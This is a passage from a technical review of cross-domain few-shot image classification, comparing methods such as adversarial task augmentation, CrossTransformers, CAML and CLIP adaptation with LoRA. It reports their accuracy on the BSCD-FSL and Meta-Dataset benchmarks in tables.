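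A second version learns how strong the random changes should be, which requires several training domains. At each step, the program picks one domain to train on and another to stand in for an unseen one. It updates the network on the first domain with the layers in place, removes the layers, measures the loss on the second domain, and adjusts $\sigma_\gamma$ and $\sigma_\beta$ to reduce it. In the experiment with added photograph collections, this version beat the networks without the layers in all twelve 5-shot comparisons, by 3.3 points on average.

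#### The reversal on BSCD-FSL

Guo and colleagues tried the hand-set version on their four more distant domains, and every method got worse. Averaged over all datasets and shot levels, Prototypical Networks fell from 59.78 to 56.72 per cent, Matching Networks from 50.21 to 46.55 and Relation Networks from 54.48 to 52.6. Prototypical Networks lost most on satellite images (4.8 points) and crop diseases (4.3), the two domains closest to ordinary photographs, and only 0.3 on X-rays, where their accuracy was already low, so distance from ordinary photographs doesn't explain the losses by itself.

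Differences in the methods and their training probably contributed. Tseng and colleagues did not test Prototypical Networks, which use a fixed distance and so have no learned comparison to overfit. They also pretrained their meta-learners with supervised learning, while Guo and colleagues do not mention doing this.

Wang and Deng retested the layers on the same four domains after supervised pretraining. At 5-shot, Relation Networks gained 2.9 points on crop diseases and 3.6 on satellite images, so the reversal was not universal. They gained nothing on skin lesions and X-rays. TPN, a third meta-learner that spreads labels from support images to similar queries, lost 9 to 12 points on every dataset except the X-rays.

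### Training on harder versions of each task

Wang and Deng's own remedy, adversarial task augmentation, makes training tasks harder instead of changing the features at random. They look for weights that work well on the worst task distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. In practice, the program starts from an ordinary episode with images $X_0$ and labels $Y$ and changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the loss:

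$$X_i=X_{i-1}+\eta\,\nabla_X L(X_{i-1},Y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After five or ten steps, the meta-learner trains on the altered images with their original labels. Because the loss comes from the meta-learner, the changes make the images harder for the current model. Wang and Deng also pass some episodes through a randomly weighted filter that alters texture but leaves shapes intact. The method still helped without the filter, though less.

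The table gives 5-shot accuracy for a GNN that starts from supervised pretraining. In the last two columns, both networks also train on each test task's support set, with the same number of altered copies of its images.

| Test dataset | GNN | GNN with adversarial tasks | The same, fine-tuned | Supervised, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 62.9 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 63.8 |
| Cars | 43.7 | 49.1 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
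| Places | 70.9 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Plantae | 48.5 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 56.5 |
| CropDiseases | 83.1 | 90.6 | 95.4 | 89.8 |
| EuroSAT | 78.7 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 81.6 |
| ISIC | 42.5 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
| ChestX | 23.9 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 61.1 |

Training on adversarial tasks raised the GNN's average by 4.1 points, bringing it level with the fine-tuned supervised network. Fine-tuning the GNN added another 4 points and put it clearly ahead on six datasets. This is one of the few cross-domain tests in which a meta-learner beats a fine-tuned baseline given the same target images. The result also fits the finding that poor adaptation at test time accounts for much of the usual gap.

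The two fine-tuned networks tie on skin lesions and X-rays. The adversarial tasks themselves added 7.5 points on crop diseases, 2.4 on skin lesions and only 0.4 on X-rays.

The supervised network never trained on the adversarial images or the random filters, so the meta-learner's lead could come from harder training images rather than from episodic training. The lead also depends on the GNN, since a Relation Network with the same training and fine-tuning averaged 61.2 per cent, practically the same as the baseline.

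### Keeping more information in the features

Doersch and colleagues designed CrossTransformers to counter supervision collapse, and their experiments test two changes separately. The first turns half of the training episodes into self-supervised ones, in which each image in the original support set becomes its own class. One randomly cropped and recoloured copy of each image goes into the new support set, and other altered copies serve as queries. The network therefore has to distinguish between images from the same original class, such as two different school buses.

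The experiment used a ResNet-34 Prototypical Network trained on ImageNet. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under two kinds of batch normalisation at test time.

| Test dataset | Normalised by the support set | Normalised by running averages |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.2 | −2.0 |
| Omniglot | +18.6 | +8.0 |
| Aircraft | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Birds | +1.3 | −10.8 |
| Textures | +0.3 | −5.8 |
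| Quick Draw | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| Fungi | −1.4 | −4.2 |
| Flowers | −1.0 | +1.4 |
| Traffic Signs | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| MSCOCO | +1.1 | −1.4 |

Accuracy improves on Omniglot, Aircraft, Quick Draw and Traffic Signs under both kinds of normalisation. These datasets need distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't teach, as the collapse explanation predicts. As a control, the team altered the images in the same way but kept the ordinary classes. Accuracy fell on almost every dataset, so the benefit comes from training the model to tell individual images apart.

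Part of the 18.6-point gain on Omniglot was a recovery, because the larger network had first dropped to 49.9 per cent, compared with 60.0 for the original Prototypical Network. Self-supervised episodes alone did not restore the advantage. On Aircraft and Traffic Signs, the improved network reached 58.0 and 58.1 per cent, still about 9 to 11 points behind the simple Finetune baseline.

#### Comparing parts of images

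The second change has a much larger effect. A Prototypical Network averages an image's feature map into one vector, which discards where things are. A CrossTransformer keeps the map, a grid of 14 by 14 positions, and builds a separate prototype for each position of the query. For position $p$ and class $c$, it compares the query's features at $p$ with those at every position $m$ of every support image $j$ of the class. This gives weights $a_{jmp}$ that add up to 1, and the prototype is the weighted sum of the support features $v_{jm}$. With $w_p$ for the query's own features at $p$, the distance from the query $x$ to the class is

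$$t^c_p=\sum_{j,m}a_{jmp}\,v_{jm},\qquad d(x,c)=\frac{1}{196}\sum_{p}\lVert t^c_p-w_p\rVert^2$$

If position $p$ shows a bird's beak, most of the weight should fall on beaks in the support photographs, so the model compares beaks with beaks. Doersch and colleagues reasoned that an unfamiliar object may still have familiar parts.

The table gives accuracy after training on ImageNet only. The third column adds the self-supervised episodes, and the fourth also adds stronger random changes to the images of ordinary episodes. The last column is the supervised baseline of Tian and colleagues, a linear classifier on frozen features.

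| Test dataset | Prototypical Network | CrossTransformer | + self-supervised episodes | + image changes | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.7 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| Omniglot | 57.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 64.9 |
| Aircraft | 51.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| Birds | 71.7 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Textures | 69.7 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Quick Draw | 53.8 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 72.7 | 62.5 |
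| Fungi | 42.1 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| Flowers | 87.3 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 91.6 |
| Traffic Signs | 47.5 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
| MSCOCO | 44.4 | 53.5 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 57.0 |
| Average without ImageNet | 58.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 68.9 |

Comparing parts raised accuracy by 10 points on ImageNet's own new classes and by 14 on average over the nine held-out datasets. The largest gains were on Aircraft (28 points), Traffic Signs (23) and Omniglot (19), none of which ImageNet covers well. Comparing parts therefore fits the problem better than random changes to the features, which had helped about equally inside and outside the training domain. The gains also suggest that much of the information a Prototypical Network fails to use is in its feature maps and is lost when the network averages them into one vector.

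The advantage did not return on two of the nine datasets, Textures and MSCOCO. A texture has no parts to line up, and the supervised baseline stays ahead on Textures. MSCOCO's objects are often small or partly hidden, and many belong to classes already in ImageNet, so whole-image features learned in training may work better than comparing parts. Adding a linear classifier on whole-image features raised accuracy on Textures from 75.6 to 80.3 per cent but lowered it on Traffic Signs from 82.7 to 75.3 per cent.

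The full CrossTransformer beats the supervised baseline on eight of the nine held-out datasets, but it uses a larger network and larger images. The baseline's score on Traffic Signs may also be too high because of the unshuffled video frames. In VTAB+MD, a fairer comparison, a fine-tuned supervised network with the same image size matched the CrossTransformer on average, but the CrossTransformer kept its lead on characters, aircraft and road signs. A meta-learner trained on one dataset can therefore hold an advantage on unfamiliar images if its design keeps the details that new classes need.

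### Recognising a task's domain

Methods that train on many domains increasingly adapt one network to each task. Some keep a set of adjustments for each training domain and choose among them for each new task, which usually requires knowing the domain of every training task. *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2025) removes that requirement. It represents a task by the average features of its support images, and makes two versions of each task by swapping images between its support and query sets. An extra loss pulls the two versions together and pushes other tasks away, so tasks from the same dataset tend to cluster without domain labels. A linear classifier could then identify a task's dataset from its representation 99.1 per cent of the time.

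The extra loss raised average accuracy by 1 to 2.4 points for two MAML variants that adjust their starting weights to the domain. All those tests used new classes from the training datasets. On Meta-Dataset, Topollai and Choromanska added their loss to Tri-M, which adjusts a shared network with one set of parameters for each domain and another set that the domains share. The next table shows accuracy on the five held-out datasets after training on the other eight. The first two rows are for the supervised networks that Li and colleagues trained. Their own method, URL, trains one network to imitate the eight separate networks and then adapts the features to each task.

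| Method | Traffic Signs | MSCOCO | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate network | 47.1 | 49.7 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| One joint network | 49.2 | 47.3 | 94.2 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| Simple CNAPs | 59.2 | 42.4 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Tri-M | 57.5 | 49.7 | 94.3 | 74.0 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| Tri-M with the task-level loss | 58.5 | 49.8 | 95.0 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 67.7 |
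| URL | 63.3 | 54.0 | 94.5 | 71.9 | 62.6 | 69.3 |

The task-level loss left the average on held-out datasets almost unchanged, at 67.7 per cent against 67.6. Its benefit on Meta-Dataset is that it works without domain labels. Recognising the training domains better does little to help with a task from outside them.

The four methods that adapt to each task beat the two plain supervised networks by 4 to 8 points on average. But URL, the most accurate of the four, learns its features by ordinary classification, like those networks, and it beats the episodically trained Simple CNAPs by 3.5 points. Adapting to the task helps on held-out domains, and this comparison provides no evidence that adaptation requires episodic training.

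Most of these datasets resemble something in the training set. MNIST is close to Omniglot, and MSCOCO and the two CIFAR datasets show everyday objects, as ImageNet does. Traffic Signs is the exception, and all six rows score below the 66.8 per cent that Finetune reached on it in 2019 after training only on ImageNet. The CrossTransformer, also trained only on ImageNet, reached 82.7 per cent. On Traffic Signs, training on seven more domains helped less than fine-tuning on the support set or comparing images part by part.

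## Does the problem persist after pre-training on very large, varied data?

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on miniImageNet or ImageNet. Since about 2021, many researchers have instead started from a large network already trained on a million images or more. DINO, for example, is trained without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, while CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions. Both often use vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

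*Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge* (2022) reports that pre-trained networks, fine-tuned without episodic training, dominated a few-shot competition. One top-ranked team tested the parts of its system separately and found that the pre-trained network and the way of fine-tuning it mattered most. The competitors trained and tested within each domain, so the result is not evidence about performance on held-out domains. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) still uses the older set-up, a ResNet-10 trained only on miniImageNet, to compare its method with others.

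### Pre-training, meta-training and fine-tuning

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) separate training into three stages. They take a pre-trained network, train it further on episodes as a Prototypical Network (with cosine similarity instead of squared distance), and then fine-tune all its weights on the support set of each test task. For fine-tuning, they make altered copies of the support images and train the network to assign each copy to the right prototype. They choose the learning rate for this stage by searching on five extra labelled tasks per dataset, which a user with a single task would not have.

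A small ViT trained on episodes from eight datasets averaged 52.8 per cent on Meta-Dataset when it started from random weights and 78.4 per cent when it started from DINO's pre-trained weights. On miniImageNet at 5-shot, accuracy rose from 49.1 to 98.0 per cent, but DINO had trained on all of ImageNet, including unlabelled pictures of miniImageNet's test classes. Hu and colleagues doubt that this overlap matters much, because CLIP did equally well after training on other pictures. But CLIP's pictures probably show many of the same kinds of object.

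The next table shows what the other two stages add to a small ViT with DINO's weights, measured by accuracy on Meta-Dataset with the nearest-mean rule.

| Test dataset | No meta-training | Meta-trained on ImageNet | Meta-trained on eight datasets | Meta-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.5 | 74.7 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Omniglot | 54.3 | 56.9 | 91.8 | 80.7 |
| Aircraft | 62.2 | 60.5 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
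| Birds | 85.4 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| Textures | 83.7 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Quick Draw | 60.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
| Fungi | 56.3 | 54.8 | 74.2 | 54.8 |
| Flowers | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Traffic Signs | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
| MSCOCO | 54.6 | 57.4 | 57.0 | 62.6 |

Meta-training on ImageNet alone raised average accuracy over the nine held-out datasets only slightly, from 67.2 to 67.7 per cent. Meta-training on eight datasets added 37 points on Omniglot, 26 on Aircraft and 18 or 19 on Fungi and Quick Draw, all of which now supplied training classes. On Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, which supplied none, it did no better than meta-training on ImageNet, averaging 55.7 per cent against 55.8. Hu and colleagues' summary compares the 55.7 with the ImageNet version's 67.7, but that higher average covers all nine held-out datasets. Even with a strong network, then, meta-training on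 one domain improves accuracy a lot on that domain and little on others.

Fine-tuning helped on datasets where meta-training had not, adding 34 points on Traffic Signs, 24 on Omniglot and 16 on Aircraft. Scores on Birds, Fungi and Flowers did not change, probably because the learning-rate search ended at zero. Hu and colleagues did not report fine-tuning on Meta-Dataset for a network that had skipped meta-training, so we can't tell whether meta-training is still useful once the network adapts to each task.

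The effect of meta-training also depends on the kind of pre-training. The table below gives average accuracy over the nine held-out datasets, before and after meta-training on ImageNet.

| Pre-training | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-small | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| DINO | ViT-base | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| Labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet | ViT-base | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | ViT-base | 58.3 | 70.3 |
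| BEiT, then labels of ImageNet-21k | ViT-base | 39.9 | 75.3 |

BEiT learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Like CLIP, it does not learn by comparing images with one another, and its features work poorly with the nearest-mean rule until further training rearranges them. Meta-training on episodes from a single dataset was enough to do this, and the benefit carried over to other domains. This is a success for single-domain meta-training, but ordinary supervised training on ImageNet might have achieved the same, and the experiment did not test this.

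Meta-training still improved DINO pre-trained networks within the training domain. On CIFAR-FS, meta-training the small ViT on episodes from the dataset's own training classes raised its 1-shot accuracy from 59.1 to 81.1 per cent. The newer meta-learners MetaOptNet and MetaQDA reached only 70.2 and 77.2 per cent with the same pre-trained network, so rankings of meta-learners based on small networks may not hold for large ones.

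### Meta-learning on top of a frozen network

Fine-tuning on every task is slow, so some researchers instead freeze the large network and meta-train only a classifier on top. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (Fifty, Duan et al., 2023) introduces one such classifier, CAML, modeled on the way large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. A frozen CLIP network turns each support image into features, and CAML joins these to a vector for the image's label. The query gets a learned "unknown" vector in place of a label. A transformer then processes the support images and the query together and predicts the query's class in a single pass.

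The label vectors all have the same length, and the angle between every pair is the same and as large as possible. With five classes and vectors of length 1, each pair has an inner product of −1/4. With this arrangement, the way the classes are numbered doesn't favour any of them.

Fifty and colleagues trained CAML on episodes from ImageNet, Fungi, MSCOCO and a collection of paintings, then tested it on eleven benchmarks without further training. They compared it with Hu and colleagues' pipeline, meta-trained on each benchmark's own training classes. CAML matched or beat that pipeline on eight of the eleven benchmarks. Two of those eight, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, are subsets of ImageNet, so they hardly count as new domains, but CAML also matched the pipeline on CUB, a bird dataset (97.1 against 97.0 per cent at 5-shot).

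CAML fell behind on CIFAR-FS (85.5 per cent against 92.2), Aircraft (79.1 against 89.3) and ChestX (22.2 against 32.1). Its ChestX score is little better than guessing. MetaOpt's linear classifier scored 27.4 per cent on ChestX using frozen CLIP features, so CAML's transformer made worse use of the X-ray features than a much simpler method did.

Fifty and colleagues also trained Prototypical Networks on the same four datasets, once with CLIP frozen and once with CLIP fine-tuned. The table gives the 5-way 1-shot accuracy of both versions.

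| Test dataset | CLIP frozen | CLIP updated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 85.3 | 92.1 | +6.8 |
| tieredImageNet | 87.3 | 93.5 | +6.2 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 72.2 | 77.9 | +5.7 |
| ChestX | 22.7 | 22.4 | −0.3 |
| Paintings | 48.3 | 38.3 | −10.0 |
| Aircraft | 62.4 | 37.9 | −24.5 |
| CUB | 87.0 | 59.4 | −27.6 |

Fifty and colleagues found that updating CLIP on episodes improved its accuracy on images like those of ImageNet but badly reduced it on birds and aircraft. Overfitting to the training domains can therefore undo what a network gained from far more varied pre-training. This does not always happen. Hu and colleagues found that meta-training CLIP on ImageNet raised accuracy on the same two datasets, by 10 points on birds and 12 on aircraft. The two teams used different training data, learning rates and episode sizes, and Fifty and colleagues did not tune their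 settings.

#### One large training set or many small ones

Freezing the network doesn't stop the classifier on top of it from overfitting to one domain. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer similar to CAML's on the features of a frozen ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained one version only on ImageNet episodes and another on 27 small datasets from nine domains, including animals, plants, vehicles and satellite images. The 27 datasets have under 165,000 images in total, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million. The table shows the 5-way 5-shot accuracy of both versions.

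| Test dataset | ImageNet episodes | Episodes from 27 small datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Animals and plants (meta-iNat) | 76.1 | 74.1 |
| Aircraft | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| ISIC | 27.9 | 31.4 |
| CUB | 79.6 | 88.9 |
| EuroSAT | 56.7 | 78.4 |

Training on the varied set improved scores by 22 points on satellite images and 9 on birds. That set already contains satellite and animal pictures, so EuroSAT and CUB are new datasets but not entirely new domains. Braccaioli and colleagues therefore also removed one domain at a time from training. The version trained on small datasets still did better than the ImageNet version on satellite images when it had never trained on any. The ImageNet version did better on large animals and human actions, where many of the test classes also occur in ImageNet.

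Most of the benefit came from adding classes. Using all the classes in each dataset instead of 20 raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 63.7 to 78.4 per cent. Using about five times as many images of the same classes then added less than a percentage point. Luo and colleagues had found the same for Prototypical Networks and ordinary classifiers.

The transformer trained on ImageNet episodes still scores low. In the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, a Prototypical Network trained only on miniImageNet scored well above it, with 73.3 per cent on EuroSAT and 39.6 per cent on ISIC. The comparison is rough because the test images and networks differ, but a larger frozen network with a meta-trained classifier does not guarantee better results on distant images.

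### Adapting with no training domain

In source-free cross-domain few-shot learning, researchers drop the training domain. They adapt a pre-trained model, usually CLIP, to each test task using only the support set and the class names. CLIP can also classify without any labelled images, by comparing a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dalmatian" and choosing the closest match.

How well that works depends heavily on the domain. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP with a ViT-B/16 network on seven datasets far from ordinary photographs. The table below shows five of them, with the paper's own method of adapting CLIP in the last two columns. The model had to choose among all the classes at once, so the scores can't be compared with 5-way results.

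| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | Frozen CLIP | One image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes | 45 | 2.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 | 90.1 |
| Skin diseases | 40 | 2.5 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 68.9 |
| Tumour tissue | 12 | 8.3 | 17.8 | 33.8 | 68.3 |
| Steel defects | 6 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 87.1 | 99.4 |
| Galaxies | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 34.1 | 60.8 |

Frozen CLIP did no better than guessing on steel defects and galaxies. Yet one labelled image of each of the six steel defects was enough to reach 87 per cent accuracy. CLIP's image features evidently separated the defects already, but CLIP lacked the link between those features and the defects' names. On galaxies and tumour tissue, the features themselves seem to be weaker.

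The four BSCD-FSL datasets differ in the same way. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene or Trust CLIP?*, measured how many support images frozen CLIP classifies correctly in 5-way 1-shot tasks. It got 62 per cent right on EuroSAT and CropDiseases, 30 on ISIC and 21 on ChestX. They then asked how far a method should rely on CLIP's own idea of a class. Suppose the error in a class mean estimated from $K$ support images has variance $v$, which shrinks as $K$ grows, and CLIP's text-based estimate is off by a fixed distance $\delta$. A mixture that gives CLIP the weight $\gamma$ has the expected squared error

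$$R(\gamma)=(1-\gamma)^2v+\gamma^2\delta^2$$

which is smallest at $\gamma=v/(v+\delta^2)$. If $v$ is 4 with one image per class and $\delta^2$ is 1, CLIP should get a weight of 0.8. With five images $v$ drops to 0.8 and the best weight to 0.44. If CLIP is far off, say $\delta^2=16$, it should get only 0.2 even with one image.

The experimental results are in the direction this reasoning predicts. Strongly changing how CLIP processes image patches improved results by 0.7 points on 1-shot tasks where frozen CLIP misclassified most support images, and worsened them by 1.3 points on the others. The team's method, CoGA, tests frozen CLIP on the support set first and uses the result to choose how to adapt.

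#### Which weights to adapt

Most of these methods build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W'=W+BA$$

At rank 16, LoRA's matrices $B$ and $A$ have 24,576 entries between them, about 4 per cent of the 589,824 in a full 768 by 768 matrix, which limits how far a handful of images can change the network. Other methods learn extra input tokens, called prompts, and leave CLIP's weights alone. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompts usually do better than LoRA on ordinary photographs. On BSCD-FSL, however, LoRA averaged 66.0 per cent at 5-shot, against 62.8 for MaPLe, the best prompt method tested at that setting.

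Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention collapse. They argue that on unfamiliar images, the part of the ViT that summarises the image attends mostly to itself instead of to the patches, and that LoRA can correct this because it changes the attention weights directly. Their evidence is mixed. Adding noise that made attention collapse also made the classes harder to separate, but they ran that test on miniImageNet. By their measure, attention collapsed slightly less with the prompt method MMRL than with LoRA, although MMRL was less accurate at 1-shot.

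Better class descriptions can partly replace adaptation, but only where CLIP already does well. Liu, Deng and Shao (2026), in *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, replaced bare class names with visual descriptions. Frozen CLIP gained 8 to 22 points on EuroSAT and CropDiseases but nothing on ISIC and ChestX. After LoRA, the gain on the first two shrank to 0.7 to 3 points, because the network had learned much the same thing from the support images.

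### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table lists recent 5-way results on BSCD-FSL. The 1-shot rows and the ReCIT row come from the CoGA paper. The other 5-shot rows come from Zhao and colleagues, whose own method is Semantic Probe. All the CLIP rows use a ViT-B/16.

| Shots | Method | Pre-training | Training on source images | ISIC | EuroSAT | CropDiseases | ChestX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
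| 1 | REAP | DINO | yes | 38.7 | 76.0 | 85.3 | 24.2 | 56.0 |
| 1 | LoRA | CLIP | no | 35.2 | 81.4 | 85.3 | 21.7 | 55.9 |
| 1 | CoGA | CLIP | no | 42.5 | 85.3 | 87.8 | 22.7 | 59.6 |
| 5 | ReCIT | DINO | yes | 54.9 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 28.9 | 68.1 |
| 5 | LoRA | CLIP | no | 50.7 | 92.6 | 96.2 | 24.4 | 66.0 |
| 5 | Semantic Probe | CLIP | no | 56.0 | 93.4 | 96.9 | 25.8 | 68.0 |

CoGA's 5-shot average is 69.0 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier results from Guo and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-10 from random weights on miniImageNet. The newer networks are much larger and were pre-trained on far more images, and the CLIP methods also get class names and written descriptions. A rise since 2020 therefore can't be credited to better few-shot methods.

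In the table, CLIP pre-training with plain LoRA beats the methods that use DINO pre-training on satellite images at both shot levels, while DINO pre-training with source training does better on chest X-rays. At 5-shot, accuracy is close to perfect on crop diseases but still within 9 points of chance on X-rays.

### From the training domain to the pre-training data

A source-free method has no single training domain to overfit to, which has largely removed the problem for satellite images and diseased leaves. On X-rays, the limits of the pre-training data now hurt performance much as the narrowness of miniImageNet did before. The choice of pre-trained network can make a large difference. When Fifty and colleagues replaced CAML's CLIP network with a larger one, pre-trained on two billion captioned images, 1-shot accuracy on Aircraft rose from 63.3 to 81.8 per cent, although the size of the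 network changed along with the data.

Pre-training on very large, varied data also makes the drop in performance on new domains harder to measure, because CLIP's undisclosed training set may include images like those in the test domains. Testing on a few fixed domains is a weak check on this, and *Improving CLIP Adaptation by Breaking Tail Alignment for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) acknowledges that the usual four may not cover real uses.

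Hu and colleagues consider some overlap between pre-training and test classes almost unavoidable with large pre-trained models, and harmless if the aim is only a good classifier from few labels. For judging a meta-learning algorithm, they recommend a stricter test in which the pre-training images come from a different domain or only from the base classes. When researchers are free to choose the pre-training, Hu and colleagues want them to report their choice and to credit a meta-learner only with its improvement over a linear classifier or fine-tuning on the same network.
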